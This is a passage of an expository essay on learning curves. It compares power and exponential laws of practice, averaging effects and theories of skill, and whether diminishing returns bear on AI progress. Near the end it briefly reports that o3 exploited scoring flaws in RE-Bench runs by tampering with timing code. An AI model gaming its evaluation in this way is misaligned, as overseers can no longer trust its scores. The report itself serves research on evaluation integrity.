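Predicting a trainee's progress is harder than describing it afterwards. Roessingh and Hilburn wanted a model that could forecast how well trainee pilots would perform at the end of a course, so that a flight simulator could adjust the difficulty during it. When Roessingh built the power law into a training device for complex perceptual and motor skills, the law's predictions were weak. It had looked ideal because estimates of b and the starting time from a few early trials would give the rest of the curve.

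Part of the explanation may be that progress is often uneven. Researchers studying telegraph operators in the 1890s found plateaus, periods when practice brought little improvement. According to Evans and colleagues, plateaus tend to disappear when experimenters allow rest and teach the best strategy at the start, conditions that many people learning a trade lack. *Non-random Deviations from the Power Law of Practice* (2009) followed a simple assembly task over a relatively long period and found slumps and breakthroughs around the general trend. The study traced one slump to a mismatch between the learner's skill level and working environment, and concluded that the power law was only a first approximation.

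The length of the measuring interval also affects how smooth progress looks. Roessingh and Hilburn imagine counting a telegraph operator's correct signals over ten hours of training. Five two-hour totals might rise steadily, while 120 five-minute totals from the same operator could show dips, peaks and plateaus.

Averaging over people smooths a curve in a similar way. The Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection* describes results on four tasks, including a word game that tests verbal fluency. The group averages improved smoothly and followed the power law well, but individual players' curves looked considerably different. According to the article, step changes are hard to tell from a smooth curve without very many observations, so smaller studies could easily have missed them.

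### Wright's law in industry

Factories have their own version of the practice curve. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright described how the cost of aeroplanes fell as manufacturers built more of them. Wright's law has the form

C = C₁Q^(−w)

where C is the cost of the latest unit, C₁ is the cost of the first, and Q is cumulative output. This is the simple practice law with cost in place of time and units produced in place of trials. A fall of 20% per doubling, the example used earlier, corresponds to an exponent of about 0.32.

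The cigar factory connects the two laws. If a worker's hourly wage is constant, the labour cost of each cigar is proportional to the time she takes to make it. Practice alone would then make that cost fall as a power of the number of cigars she has made.

A factory's cumulative output, however, combines the practice of many workers. If ten workers have each made a million cigars, the factory has made ten million, but each worker has the experience of making only one million. A firm also loses skill when experienced people leave. Unlike a learner repeating a fixed task, though, it can lower the floor by redesigning the product or buying a faster machine.

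The evidence that practice causes improvement is better for people than for factories, because experimenters decide how many trials a learner does and when. In the skydiving experiment, people were temporarily slower after a night without practice and got faster with further trials, so time alone cannot explain the improvement. In industry, output usually rises over time, and a fall in cost can also come from research or cheaper materials that would have arrived without the extra production.

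## Individual learners and the case for an exponential law

In *The power law repealed* (2000), Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort used individual learners' records to test whether the power law of practice was a product of averaging. They collected 40 data sets from 24 experiments, covering 475 people and 7,910 learning series. A series is one person's record in one condition of an experiment, sometimes on a single item. The tasks included memory search, visual search, counting, mental arithmetic and motor learning.

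Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort proposed replacing the power law of practice with an exponential law after fitting both curves to each individual's practice data separately. According to *On the time course of short-term forgetting*, the exponential described learning better in more than 80% of individual cases, while averaging the data biased the comparison towards the power law.

Two technical details can also bias the comparison. Many earlier fits left out the floor, which puts the exponential at a disadvantage. Allowing for earlier practice gives the power law an extra adjustable number, E, but adds no flexibility to the exponential. As Evans and colleagues point out, an exponential keeps its shape when it shifts sideways. Be^(−b(N + E)) is Be^(−bN) multiplied by the constant e^(−bE), so the size of the initial gap already absorbs any earlier practice.

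### The relative learning rate

Both laws say that improvement slows down, but they give different reasons. The difference shows up in the relative learning rate, which is the share of the remaining possible improvement that a learner gains per trial. If T is the time taken on trial N and A is the floor, it equals

−(dT/dN)/(T − A)

The relative learning rate for the exponential, T = A + Be^(−bN), is b on every trial. For the power law, T = A + B(N + E)^(−b), it is b/(N + E), which falls with practice. The table compares an exponential with a rate of 0.05 to a power law with an exponent of 0.4 and no earlier practice.

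| Trial N | Exponential: relative rate | Further trials to halve the gap | Power law: relative rate | Further trials to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 14 | 0.4 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 14 | 0.04 | 47 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 14 | 0.004 | 466 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 14 | 0.0004 | 4,657 |

Under an exponential law, gains shrink only because there is less left to gain, while under a power law the learner also gets worse at closing the remaining gap. The dispute is therefore about whether learning slows down in this second sense, and if it does, a theory of skill has to explain why. One explanation, which Evans and colleagues trace to the 1981 survey, is that several learning processes run at different speeds, and the fast ones finish early and leave only the slow ones.

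*Playing off the curve*, a study of chess players, illustrates a constant relative rate with a player who starts at 1,000 rating points and will end up at 1,500. Each year the player gains about 20% of the points still missing, which is 100 points in the first year, 80 in the second and 64 in the third.

But the rate is constant only on the Elo scale. Measured by Bradley–Terry strength, the same player closes 4.6% of the gap in the first year, 6.5% in the second and 8.4% in the third, and the absolute gains also grow.

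Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort also proposed a function that contains both laws, which they called APEX:

T = A + Be^(−aN)N^(−b)

With a = 0, APEX is a power law, and with b = 0 it is an exponential approach. Its relative learning rate is a + b/N, which falls at first, as under a power law, and then levels off at a. If a is 0.01 and b is 0.4, the two terms are equal at trial 40, and after that the exponential term is larger. In their data, APEX fitted better than a power law with an allowance for earlier practice.

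### How averaging produces a power law

Take two learners with relative rates of 0.1 and 0.01 and the same room for improvement. Each follows an exact exponential.

| Trial N | Fast learner's gap | Slow learner's gap | Average gap | Relative rate of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.055 |
| 10 | 37% | 90% | 64% | 0.036 |
| 25 | 8% | 78% | 43% | 0.019 |
| 50 | 1% | 61% | 31% | 0.011 |
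| 100 | 0% | 37% | 18% | 0.010 |

The relative rate of the average falls from 0.055 towards 0.01, although neither learner's rate changes. Early on, both learners contribute to the improvement. By trial 50 the fast learner has almost nothing left to gain, so the average improves at the slow learner's rate. Whenever learners' rates differ, the relative rate of the average falls at a speed equal to the variance of their rates, weighting each learner by their remaining gap.

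With only two learners the fall eventually stops. With a whole population it can continue indefinitely. Suppose the rates λ follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions for positive quantities, with shape k and scale c. Its density is λ^(k−1)e^(−λ/c)/(Γ(k)c^k), where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. If everyone starts with the same gap, the average share of the gap left after N trials is

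∫ e^(−λN) λ^(k−1)e^(−λ/c)/(Γ(k)c^k) dλ

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. Combining the two exponentials gives e^(−λ(N + 1/c)), and the integral of λ^(k−1) times that is Γ(k)(N + 1/c)^(−k). Dividing by Γ(k)c^k leaves

(1 + cN)^(−k)

This is exactly the power law of practice with exponent k and earlier practice E = 1/c. Its relative rate, k/(N + 1/c), falls as N grows, so an analyst who saw only the average would conclude that learning slows down. The analyst would also infer 1/c trials of earlier practice that nobody had done. The same algebra applies when an AI system makes repeated attempts at problems of unequal difficulty.

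For example, if k is 0.4 and c is 0.125, the mean rate is 0.05. After 100 trials, the average gap is still 35% of its starting size. A single learner with a rate of 0.05 would have less than 1% of the gap left.

Murre and Chessa (2011), in *Power laws from individual differences in learning and forgetting*, prove that averaging exponentials produces a power function when their rates follow certain distributions. This confirmed what earlier simulations had suggested. The proof covers differences in learning rate but not in starting point or floor. It also leaves out sampling noise, which tends to produce still more spurious power laws.

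The proof shows that averaging can produce a power law, but whether averaging explains the power laws psychologists found depends on how much learners differ. For a gamma distribution, the standard deviation of the learning rates divided by their mean is 1/√k, where k is the exponent of the averaged curve. An exponent of 0.4 therefore requires a standard deviation about 1.6 times the mean. A standard deviation of half the mean would give an exponent of 4, far above the exponents between 0 and 1 in the 1981 survey. Under this distribution, differences in rate would have to be very large to explain the observed power laws on their own. However, differences between items and conditions add to the spread, and in noisy data a curve can look like a power law without being exactly one.

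*On the time course of short-term forgetting* found the same pattern in people's sense of balance. For individuals, a power function's typical error was on average 31% larger than an exponential's. When the researchers fitted one curve of each type to all 921 data points, the difference was negligible.

Averaging can't explain the opposite result. If people each follow a power law with a different exponent, the relative rate of their average falls even faster, so the average would not look exponential.

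### A delayed exponential

Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort's 2000 result had two possible weaknesses. An exponential with a floor might have fit better because it is flexible enough to match more kinds of data, including noise. And if people learn slowly at first, a power law is at a disadvantage, because it falls fastest there. Evans and colleagues, including Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort, tested both possibilities on data from 17 experiments.

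They gave each law a version with a delay. The delayed exponential is

T = A + B(τ + 1)/(τ + e^(bN))

where τ is zero or more. At τ = 0 it is the ordinary exponential approach. With a larger τ, improvement starts slowly, speeds up and then slows again. The relative learning rate begins at about b/(τ + 1) and rises to b, the reverse of what a power law predicts. Algebraically, the remaining gap follows a logistic curve running downwards.

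Evans and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each person and condition but assumed that the parameters came from a common population. This let them use data from other people to make a noisy estimate more reliable without averaging the curves. They compared the laws using a measure of how well each would predict new data, one that accounts for a formula's flexibility as well as its number of parameters.

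An exponential law won in 15 of the 17 data sets, the delayed version in 11 and the ordinary version in four. A delayed power law won in the other two, both on mental arithmetic, and the ordinary power law never won. In two of the 11 wins for the delayed exponential, again on mental arithmetic, the margin over the ordinary exponential was small, and one of the two wins for the delayed power law was close to a tie. Only one data set was consistent with the suspicion that a power law had lost because a delay was ignored.

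The power law also gave implausible values at both ends of practice. For one participant who learned to produce a sequence of key presses, the exponential gave a typical time of 6.3 seconds on the first trial and 1.71 seconds after unlimited practice. The power law gave 15.9 seconds and 0.11 seconds, and the latter is hardly enough time to press several keys in order.

One participant's results in an alphabet arithmetic experiment show the effect the delay can have. In this task, people check statements such as F + 9 = O, at first by counting nine letters on from F and, after enough repetition, by remembering the answer. This participant's estimates were τ = 8.2 and b = 0.0033, so the relative learning rate rose about ninefold over practice. The time saved per trial grew until about trial 640, then began to shrink. Researchers have attributed this pattern to the switch from calculating to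 remembering, though the formula only describes the shape of the curve.

A delay makes absolute gains grow at first only if τ is above 1, and the average estimates for the 17 data sets ran from 0.5 to 4.2. At 0.5, learning starts at two thirds of its eventual relative rate, and absolute gains shrink from the start. At 4.2, learning starts at about a fifth of that rate.

### Separate curves for separate strategies

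A person who finds a better way of doing a task is no longer quite repeating the same task, and their performance can jump suddenly. Neither a power-law nor an exponential curve will capture such a jump, because both are smooth. Anglim (2011), in a doctoral thesis on skill acquisition, lists these strategy shifts and averaging as the two main challenges to the power law.

In the 1990s psychologists looked for shifts between calculation and recall in mental arithmetic. Before each two-digit multiplication, participants had less than a second to choose whether to recall the answer or work it out, and the experimenters recorded their choice on every trial. A single power law explained more than 99% of the variation in the group averages. But for individuals who used both strategies often, separate power laws for calculation and recall predicted solution times better than one power law for the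 task. Most people went back and forth between the strategies rather than switching permanently.

A longer record comes from one man who practised mental multiplication for more than 600 sessions. After session 500, his trainers taught him a more efficient method for the harder problems. He was slower at first than he had been with the old method, but later became faster. If practice is counted separately for each strategy, improvement within each one can follow a power law even though the whole record does not.

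Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, looked for the same thing in a much larger sample, but without knowing what strategies people used. They took the first 500 scores from 25,280 learning curves on four tasks from Lumosity, an online brain-training service run by the company where Hardy worked. Group averages of this kind of data had looked smooth.

Each curve could consist of up to ten power laws, each covering at least 50 scores, and an extra piece was accepted only if it improved the fit enough to justify its added parameters. After an estimate of measurement noise was subtracted, a single power law explained 86% of the variation in individual scores and the piecewise version explained 90.7%. Two or three pieces were most common. In curves with more than one, the first piece typically lasted about 125 sessions of the exercise.

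Performance dropped immediately after 78% of the transitions, but within 50 further sessions the new power law was ahead of the old one in over 80% of cases. One would expect this if people try an unfamiliar method, do worse for a while and end up better than before. Forgetting after a break could explain the drop, but not the higher level afterwards.

Some of the transitions are probably not real. In simulations, the procedure wrongly split about 18% of curves that had only one piece, and it missed every break in about 22% of those with several. Donner and Hardy also did not observe strategies directly, but inferred them from the shape of the curve. The participants had chosen to play the same game at least 500 times, and those who gave their age averaged about 51, so the shifts may be more or less frequent in other learners.

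Sharp transitions are a problem for the delayed exponential as well. Evans and colleagues tested it on another set of alphabet arithmetic data, in which 71% of practice series contained a sharp transition. It performed better than the other three laws but still failed for about half of the series, because people who had found the fast method occasionally went back to the slow one. They concluded that it was an inadequate model for those data. They also accept that outside the laboratory fatigue can make people slower, and that progress can stop until somebody finds a new method.

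### Several speeds of learning in one person

Averaging the exponential curves of many learners can produce a power law, and the same calculation applies to the components of one person's skill. If the components improve exponentially at different rates, and the time for the task is the sum of their times, the total follows a mixture of exponentials. With a suitable spread of rates, that mixture is close to a power law. The fall in the relative learning rate is then real rather than an artefact of averaging across people, because each round of practice closes a smaller fraction of that person's remaining gap.

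*Human learning*, by the psychologist Karl Newell with Mayer-Kress and Liu, presents the choice as between a power law and several characteristic time scales, meaning a sum of exponentials with different rates. (Karl Newell is not the Allen Newell of the 1981 survey.) The skydiving experiment seems to show at least two time scales, with a quick recovery each morning and slower improvement over the four days.

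Evans and colleagues take their results to mean that practice effects usually have a single time scale. They make an exception for mental arithmetic, where their method sometimes selected a power law and where learning may well proceed at several speeds. But a sum of only two or three exponentials is hard to detect in a short record. If one component is 50 times slower than another, it will look like a constant over a few hundred trials, and the fitted floor will include it.

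### What defenders of the power law can still say

The longest records fit the power law better. At a relative rate of 0.0022 per trial, the estimate for the key-pressing participant, a learner halves the remaining gap every 315 trials and has less than a billionth of it left after 10,000. The cigar makers were apparently still getting faster after millions of cigars, which no single exponential at anything like that rate can reproduce. An advocate of the exponential would have to invoke new methods, slower components of the skill, or the departure of slow workers. These explanations are all plausible, but they could be used to explain away almost any long record.

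Defenders of the power law can also point to Donner and Hardy's data, where piecewise power laws explained 90.57% of the variation and piecewise exponentials with the same number of parameters explained 90.43%. This is weak support because the difference is tiny and Donner and Hardy had replaced the raw scores with values based on rank, so that all scores on a task followed a bell curve. Such a change of scale can make one kind of curve look more like another. Allowing breaks between pieces also improved the fit far more than the choice of formula within them.

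The average curve is enough for some purposes, such as predicting the output of 500 new factory workers. If their learning rates differ enough, a power law will forecast the group's output better than an exponential with the average rate, even if every worker learns exponentially. The group's falling relative rate of learning does not show that each worker's relative rate falls.

More recent studies still rely on averages. *Impaired instance acquisition as a cause of the comorbidity of learning disorders* (2025) fitted power functions to the median times of three groups of young adults. *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education* (2026) used a very large sample from Chinese classrooms. The average share of correct answers rose from 65.6% the first time a pupil practised a given pitch to 70.4% the fifth time and 72.7% the thirtieth.

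That study states that its curve is an average and so cannot establish a law for individual pupils. It also notes that only pupils who keep practising reach high repetition counts, which could inflate the late gains. As a check, it includes a second curve based only on the 17,518 records with at least 30 repetitions, so the same records count at every point. This removes the effect of pupils dropping out, but the average still mixes fast and slow learners.

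When a person practises one fixed task with one method, the evidence from individual learners favours an exponential approach to a limit, often after a delay. The case is weaker for mental arithmetic and for practice that lasts years. Neither the exponential nor the power law describes the moment somebody finds a better method.

The choice between the two laws matters most for long forecasts. Suppose that at trial 100 a learner is 2 seconds above the floor and has a relative learning rate of 0.004. Under both laws, the next trial would save about 0.008 seconds. By trial 1,000 the learner would be 0.05 seconds above the floor under the exponential law and 0.80 seconds above it under the power law (with an exponent of 0.4 and no earlier practice). One more trial would then save little under either law, about 0.0002 seconds under the exponential and 0.0003 under the power law. Under both laws,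 once improvement is under way and the method stays the same, each trial saves less time than the one before.

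## Why practice brings smaller gains, and whether that applies to machines

Whether we should expect machines to slow down as human learners do depends on why people slow down. If people stop improving because their fingers can move only so fast, the evidence from human practice has little bearing on AI. That evidence is much more relevant if whatever slows people also slows every other system that learns by trial and error.

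Most theories of why gains shrink with practice date from when psychologists generally accepted the power law. Logan (1992), in *Shapes of Reaction-Time Distributions and Shapes of Learning Curves*, points out that few strictly require a power law and that most could produce another curve with different settings. Their agreement with the law is therefore weak evidence for it. But the theories also explain why gains shrink at all, which needs explaining even if individual learners follow an exponential curve.

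### Selecting faster methods

In Crossman's 1959 theory, a learner starts with several ways of doing a task, uses them about equally often, and gradually settles on one. A simple version shows why this slows down. Suppose that after each trial the learner becomes more likely to repeat a method that was faster than average, and less likely to repeat a slower one, in proportion to the difference. The average time T then falls at the rate

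dT/dN = −kV

where V is the variance of the times taken by the methods in use, and k is how strongly the learner reacts to each result. Selection depends on differences between methods, and it removes those differences as it proceeds.

For example, suppose four methods take 5, 6, 8 and 10 seconds and start out equally likely, with k = 0.01. The average starts at 7.25 seconds and falls to 5.39 after 100 trials, 5.13 after 200 and 5.05 after 300. The first hundred trials cut the average by 1.86 seconds, and the third hundred by only 0.08. By then only the two fastest methods matter, and the average approaches five seconds exponentially, with each further hundred trials removing about 63% of the remaining gap.

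The curve is different if there is always a slightly faster method to find. If the methods' times above the floor follow a gamma distribution with shape m and scale c, the average time above the floor after N trials is m/(kN + 1/c), which is a power law with an exponent of 1. The same rule for choosing methods gives an exponential when the list of methods is short and a power law when the range is continuous. Logan left open whether the variability of a learner's times would also shrink as a power law under Crossman's theory. In the continuous version it does, because the standard deviation is √m/(kN + 1/c).

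### Learning larger patterns

Rosenbloom and Newell favoured the theory of chunking, in which people perform a task by recognising patterns in it. They assumed that a person handles one large pattern faster than its separate parts, that people learn new patterns at a constant average rate, and that larger patterns recur less often.

Seibel's ten lights show why larger patterns are rarer. A particular on-off pattern of two given lights comes up about once in 4 trials, of five lights about once in 32, and of all ten about once in 1,023. A learner who knows the patterns for pairs can use that knowledge on every trial, but one who has learned a particular ten-light pattern will wait about a thousand trials to use it again, and has over a thousand such patterns to learn.

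How quickly the gains shrink depends on the task. Suppose response time is proportional to the number of chunks needed, so doubling chunk size halves the time. If the number of trials needed to master chunks of size s grows as s^m, response time after N trials falls as N^(−1/m), a power law. If the number of trials needed instead doubles with every light added to the chunk, chunk size grows only as log N and response time falls as 1/log N, which is eventually slower than any power law.

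Rosenbloom and Newell built a computer model of the theory, but it ran so slowly that they tested it on only nine trials with five lights. For longer practice they used a simpler program that estimated how many processing cycles the full model would need. It counted 13 cycles for each trial plus 31 for each pattern used, so a trial would need 168 cycles with five separate patterns and 44 with a single large one. Over 72,633 simulated trials, the estimates followed a power law.

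The simulation shows that chunking can produce such a curve, but it doesn't explain the speed of human learning. If the program had learned a chunk at every opportunity, it would have mastered the whole task within about four passes through the 1,023 patterns. Rosenbloom and Newell slowed it down by giving it only a 1% chance of learning at each opportunity.

### Strengthening rules and removing steps

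Anderson attributes improvement to each mental step getting faster and the number of steps falling. He treats a skill as a set of rules, each with a strength S that grows with use. Applying a rule takes C + A/S, where C is a fixed time and A/S is the time needed to select the rule. If every trial added one permanent unit of strength, time would fall as a power of practice with an exponent of 1, but observed exponents are usually between 0.1 and 0.6.

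Anderson attributes the difference to forgetting. If the strength added by a trial decays as j^(−d) when the trial is j trials old, total strength after P trials grows roughly as P^(1−d), so the practice curve has exponent 1 − d. The faster people forget, the less they gain from further practice, because more of each session goes into replacing what they have lost.

In the skydiving experiment, Anderson and colleagues estimated a decay exponent of 0.61, which implies a practice exponent of 0.39. The power curve they fitted directly had an exponent of 0.41. The two values are close, but they come from the same data, so their agreement shows consistency and isn't an independent test. The forgetting model also explained the slow start each morning, which the power curve missed. The most recent trials add a lot of strength that fades quickly, so much of it is gone by the next day.

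The fit also required measuring time in blocks of practice rather than hours. By this measure, memories aged 32 blocks during a practice session but only about 9.6 blocks between one day's session and the next. Anderson and colleagues suggest that forgetting may depend more on the number of intervening events than on the hours elapsed.

Removing steps might seem to offer faster progress. If every improvement cuts the number of steps by a fixed percentage, and improvements arrive at a constant rate, the number of steps falls exponentially. Anderson avoids this conclusion by assuming that each improvement requires the learner to hold more of the task in mind than the one before. The need for working memory grows exponentially with the number of improvements, whereas practice increases the available memory only as a power of the number of trials. The number of improvements, i, is then

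i = a + b log P

so improvements accumulate as a logarithmic curve. If each doubling of practice brings one improvement that removes 10% of the steps, the number of steps falls as P^(−0.15). Total time is steps multiplied by time per step, and the two exponents add up.

These assumptions are plausible, but Anderson chose them to show that his theory was consistent with the power law. He admits that precise statements about memory are not possible for some kinds of improvement. If individual learners mostly follow an exponential, the simpler version he set aside may describe them better.

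### The fastest of many memories

Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, proposed that practice replaces calculation with memory. A novice starts with a general procedure, such as adding by counting, and stores a separate memory of the answer each time. When the same problem returns, the procedure and the retrieval of every stored memory start at the same time, and she gives the answer that arrives first. The more memories she has stored, the sooner the first answer tends to arrive.

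Logan's mathematics treats the memories as random draws. Let F(x) be the chance that one memory arrives within x seconds of the floor. If the draws are independent, the chance that all N take longer is (1 − F(x))^N. Suppose F(x) = (x/s)^c for small x, which means that the lower tail of the distribution is a power. For large N,

(1 − (x/s)^c)^N ≈ e^(−N(x/s)^c)

The right-hand side stays the same if x shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/c) as N rises. The shortest time therefore falls as a power of N, with exponent 1/c. When c is 2.5, the exponent is 0.4, as in the earlier practice curve example.

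A different lower tail in the distribution of retrieval times gives a different curve. If each memory has a 5% chance of having the shortest possible retrieval time, the chance that none of N memories is that fast is 0.95^N. Once further gains can come only from such memories, the average time approaches its limit exponentially as N grows.

With the power tail, the theory predicts that c determines both how fast people improve and how widely their times vary at any stage, which rival theories don't predict. An experimenter can therefore estimate c in two ways and compare the answers. Logan did this with 36 people who each saw 12 alphabet arithmetic problems 36 times. By the end, the extra time for each additional letter of counting had fallen from 469 to 17 milliseconds, a sign that people had largely stopped counting.

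The rate of improvement implied an average c of 1.50, while the spread of times implied 1.20. The difference was statistically significant, which contradicted the theory. In a second experiment, on counting dots, the estimates were 1.44 and 1.01. That difference was not significant, but with only six data sets the test could easily have missed a real one. Logan still regarded the theory as mostly confirmed, because a formula with three adjustable numbers explained about 94% of the variation in the dot-counting data. But he had averaged the times across people, so the objection to averaged curves applies here too.

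The psychologist Rickard found stronger evidence against the instance theory by testing people on invented arithmetic problems. By about the 60th exposure to each problem, people had switched entirely from calculating the answer to remembering it. Neither the average time nor its variability followed a power law over the whole record, though a power law did hold within each strategy.

### The highest of N tries

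The best invention, chess program or training method is usually the one with the highest result. If P(x) is the chance that one try exceeds x, about N × P(x) of N tries will exceed it. The best of N tries is therefore typically roughly at the x for which N × P(x) = 1.

Suppose the upper tail is exponential, P(x) = e^(−x/m). Setting N × e^(−x/m) = 1 gives

x = m ln N

Each doubling of the number of tries adds the same amount, 0.69m, which is a logarithmic curve. For a heavy tail, in which very high values are much more common, let P(x) = (x/x₀)^(−α). The same step gives

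x = x₀N^(1/α)

which is a power law. The table gives the median best result for different numbers of tries. In the second column, the shortest time has a lower tail with c = 2.5 and a slowest possible try of 10 seconds. The bell curve has a standard deviation of 1, the exponential has m = 1, and the heavy tail has x₀ = 1 and α = 2.

| Tries N | Shortest time | Highest: bell curve | Highest: exponential tail | Highest: heavy tail |
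|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.6 s | 0 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 3.4 s | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 1.4 s | 2.5 | 5.0 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 0.54 s | 3.2 | 7.3 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 0.22 s | 3.8 | 9.6 | 120 |

The search is equally simple in every column, and only the distribution of results differs. With the bell curve, each tenfold increase in tries adds less than the one before. With a heavy tail and α below 1, the typical best result grows faster than the number of tries, so returns increase. A search made up of random tries therefore doesn't necessarily have diminishing returns.

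The last two columns also show the effect of rescaling. A value x in the exponential column becomes e^(x/2) in the heavy-tail column. Bradley–Terry strength is likewise an exponential function of Elo rating.

This assumes that each try starts from scratch, but research often builds on the best result so far. If every try has the same small chance of improving the best result by 10%, that result grows exponentially with the number of tries. Diminishing returns reappear only if the chance or size of an improvement falls as the best result rises.

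### The inference from practice to machine intelligence

The argument from human practice to AI needs four premises:

1. People who practise a task eventually gain less from each further trial.
2. The cause is something general about learning or search, and not a limit peculiar to human bodies and brains.
3. Improving AI is practice in the relevant sense, with computing power and research effort as the trials.
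4. The supply of trials won't grow fast enough to make up for the shrinking gains.

If all four claims hold, progress in AI will slow down. The evidence for the first is good as long as the task and method stay the same. The second is partly right. The arithmetic of selecting among methods and keeping the best of N tries is the same for a machine as for a person. But that arithmetic allows several curves, and we cannot infer the distribution of good AI designs from people's reaction times.

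In 1990 Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland modelled practice with a small three-layer neural network. According to Logan, the network sped up as a power function only when they held the connections between the first two layers fixed and let the rest change. So machines can reproduce the human curve, but whether they do can depend on how the network is set up.

The first of several objections to the other two premises concerns the measure. Time cannot fall below some minimum, which Logan suggests may be the time needed to perceive the problem and respond. Any learner who keeps getting faster must improve more slowly near that minimum. Intelligence has no known limit close to the level of present systems, so the exponential law, which describes a learner approaching a limit, is a poor guide to it. Part of the argument still holds, because gains in speed can shrink even without a minimum time. On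 the curve T = 10N^(−0.4), which has no such minimum, speed grows as N^0.4, and the thousandth trial adds only about a sixteenth as much speed as the tenth.

A more serious problem is that practice improves a skill, while intelligence usually means the ability to handle many tasks, including new ones. According to the instance theory, learning is tied to the practised problems and should transfer poorly to others. Rickard also found that learning was highly specific. Someone who has memorised that F + 9 = O has not become more intelligent, so a slowdown in that learning is weak evidence about how intelligence grows. The best reply is that an AI system's general ability may consist of a very large number of specific skills. If the system learns the common skills first and the remaining ones are increasingly rare, the argument from chunking would apply to the whole collection.

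Human learners also can't enlarge their own brains. In Anderson's theory, limited working memory makes improvements come more and more slowly. If a machine's memory doubled every year, his equations would allow improvements at a constant rate per year, and the number of steps a task takes would fall exponentially. This undermines the inference from human practice to machines wherever the bottleneck is something engineers can buy or build.

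The freedom to redesign does not by itself remove diminishing returns. Factories replace their machines and redesign their products, yet their costs often follow a power law in cumulative output. Anderson included machine building by industrial plants in his list of cases, commenting that the law appeared there "suspiciously". But AI systems may help design their successors, whereas a factory's new machines usually just make the product.

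The argument is weakest where it moves from trials to calendar time. A person has one body and a limited number of hours, so trials per week can't grow for long. An AI developer can buy more computers and run many copies of a system at once. As the opening example showed, a power law in the input becomes exponential growth over time when the input doubles every year. Even perfect evidence of diminishing returns per trial would therefore leave the fourth premise unsupported. Someone who expects a slowdown has to argue separately that money, chips, data or electricity will stop growing fast enough. That argument is reasonable, but studies of practice don't provide evidence for it.

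Finally, progress in AI comes from a succession of systems. Suppose each system starts at its predecessor's final level, closes half the gap to its own ceiling every year, and is replaced after two years. If the first starts at zero and the ceilings are 100, 200, 400 and 800, the four systems finish at about 75, 169, 342 and 686. Each system gains half as much in its second year as in its first, yet the final level roughly doubles from one system to the next. If the ceiling rose by only 100 each time, progress would be nearly linear.

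The Lumosity records suggest that something similar happens within a person who finds a better method. A defender of the inference can answer that each system with a higher ceiling may be harder to find than the last, in which case the series will slow down too. The practice curves of individual systems cannot settle this, because they don't show how fast the ceilings rise.

### Experts and AI agents on the same research tasks

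A direct comparison between people and machines avoids some of these problems. In 2024 METR published RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning research, such as making code run faster on a graphics processor. Its designers, Wijk, Lin and colleagues, collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts. They gave the same tasks to AI agents, which are language models that can write and run code on their own. A score of 0 meant no improvement on the starting solution, and 1 meant matching a strong reference solution.

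With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents produced many solutions early on but gained less than the experts from extra time.

The 32-hour result is a best-of-N comparison, which takes the best of several separate attempts, and no one worked on a single attempt for 32 hours. The experts' advantage may come from greater variation among their attempts, which would make the best of several much better than a typical one. The ratios also depend on where the scale puts zero. An agent with four times the experts' score made four times as much progress from the starting solution on that scale, but that doesn't make it four times as good at research.

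PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, found a similar pattern on longer tasks. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues asked agents and people with doctoral training in machine learning to reproduce the results of recent research papers from scratch. o1 was ahead in the first hours, but people were ahead after about a day. On three papers, the best of three human attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. The sample is small, and both comparisons used models that later systems have far surpassed.

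Scores from newer models are also harder to interpret, because a rising score could reflect better cheating as well as better research. METR reported in June 2025 that o3, a later OpenAI model, had exploited flaws in the scoring in about 30% of its RE-Bench runs, for example by tampering with the code that measured its speed.

Since then, the main evidence up to 2026 has been METR's time horizon, whose original tasks included RE-Bench. It compares successive models by the length of the tasks they can complete, so it does not measure how much one model gains from more time to work. The agents of 2024 had steeply diminishing returns from working longer on a task, yet the length of the tasks that models could complete kept growing exponentially across generations, as described earlier.

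## How machine performance rises with computing power

Engineers routinely double the computing power behind their programs, an experiment no one can run on a human learner's brain. As a rule of thumb, each doubling of resources adds roughly the same amount of capability.

### The rule of equal gains

Supporters of this rule cite examples from outside AI. Adding half a megabyte of memory to a home computer in the late 1980s helped about as much as adding two gigabytes to a PC some twenty years later, because each upgrade roughly doubled the memory. A programmer can write a noticeably better program in two years than in one, but adding a single day to the first year would make no noticeable difference. Nervous systems range from a few hundred neurons in a worm to billions in mammals, and each clear step up in ability seems to require multiplying the number of neurons rather than adding a fixed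 number.

Most of these examples rest on impressions, and they mix the two meanings of "the same gain" distinguished at the start. Chess programs gain a similar number of rating points with each doubling of computing power, so their ratings follow a logarithmic curve. In chip design, each doubling of the input is supposed to double the output, which would be a power law with an exponent of 1 and no diminishing returns.

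A second objection is that better algorithms can break the pattern. In the 1970s cryptographers published a 129-digit number and challenged anyone to factor it. One estimate put the work at about 10¹⁵ years on a machine performing one arithmetic operation per nanosecond. Researchers factored it in 1994, mainly because they had found much faster methods. The usual reply is that most jobs have many parts. If a task takes 10% of the time on a job, even an infinitely fast algorithm for it saves only that 10%. This reply holds for broad projects but not for factoring, where running the algorithm is nearly the whole job.

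Human evolution is also hard to fit to the rule. Over five or six million years, our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size, which is less than two doublings, yet their abilities grew enormously. Defenders of the rule reply that apes already had highly developed brains and lacked only symbolic thought, so a small addition was enough. They may be right, but then a gain can be far larger than the rule implies when one missing part holds back all the others.

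In *Three Observations*, Altman applied a similar rule to AI models, claiming that intelligence is roughly the logarithm of resources. By resources he chiefly meant training computation, data, and inference computation, which is used to run the model. He added that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. If the same decline applied to everything that goes into a model, a developer with a fixed budget could double its resources 3.3 times a year. He cited scaling laws as evidence that gains are predictable, but these laws describe a model's error, and connecting error to intelligence requires a separate argument.

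### Playing strength in board games

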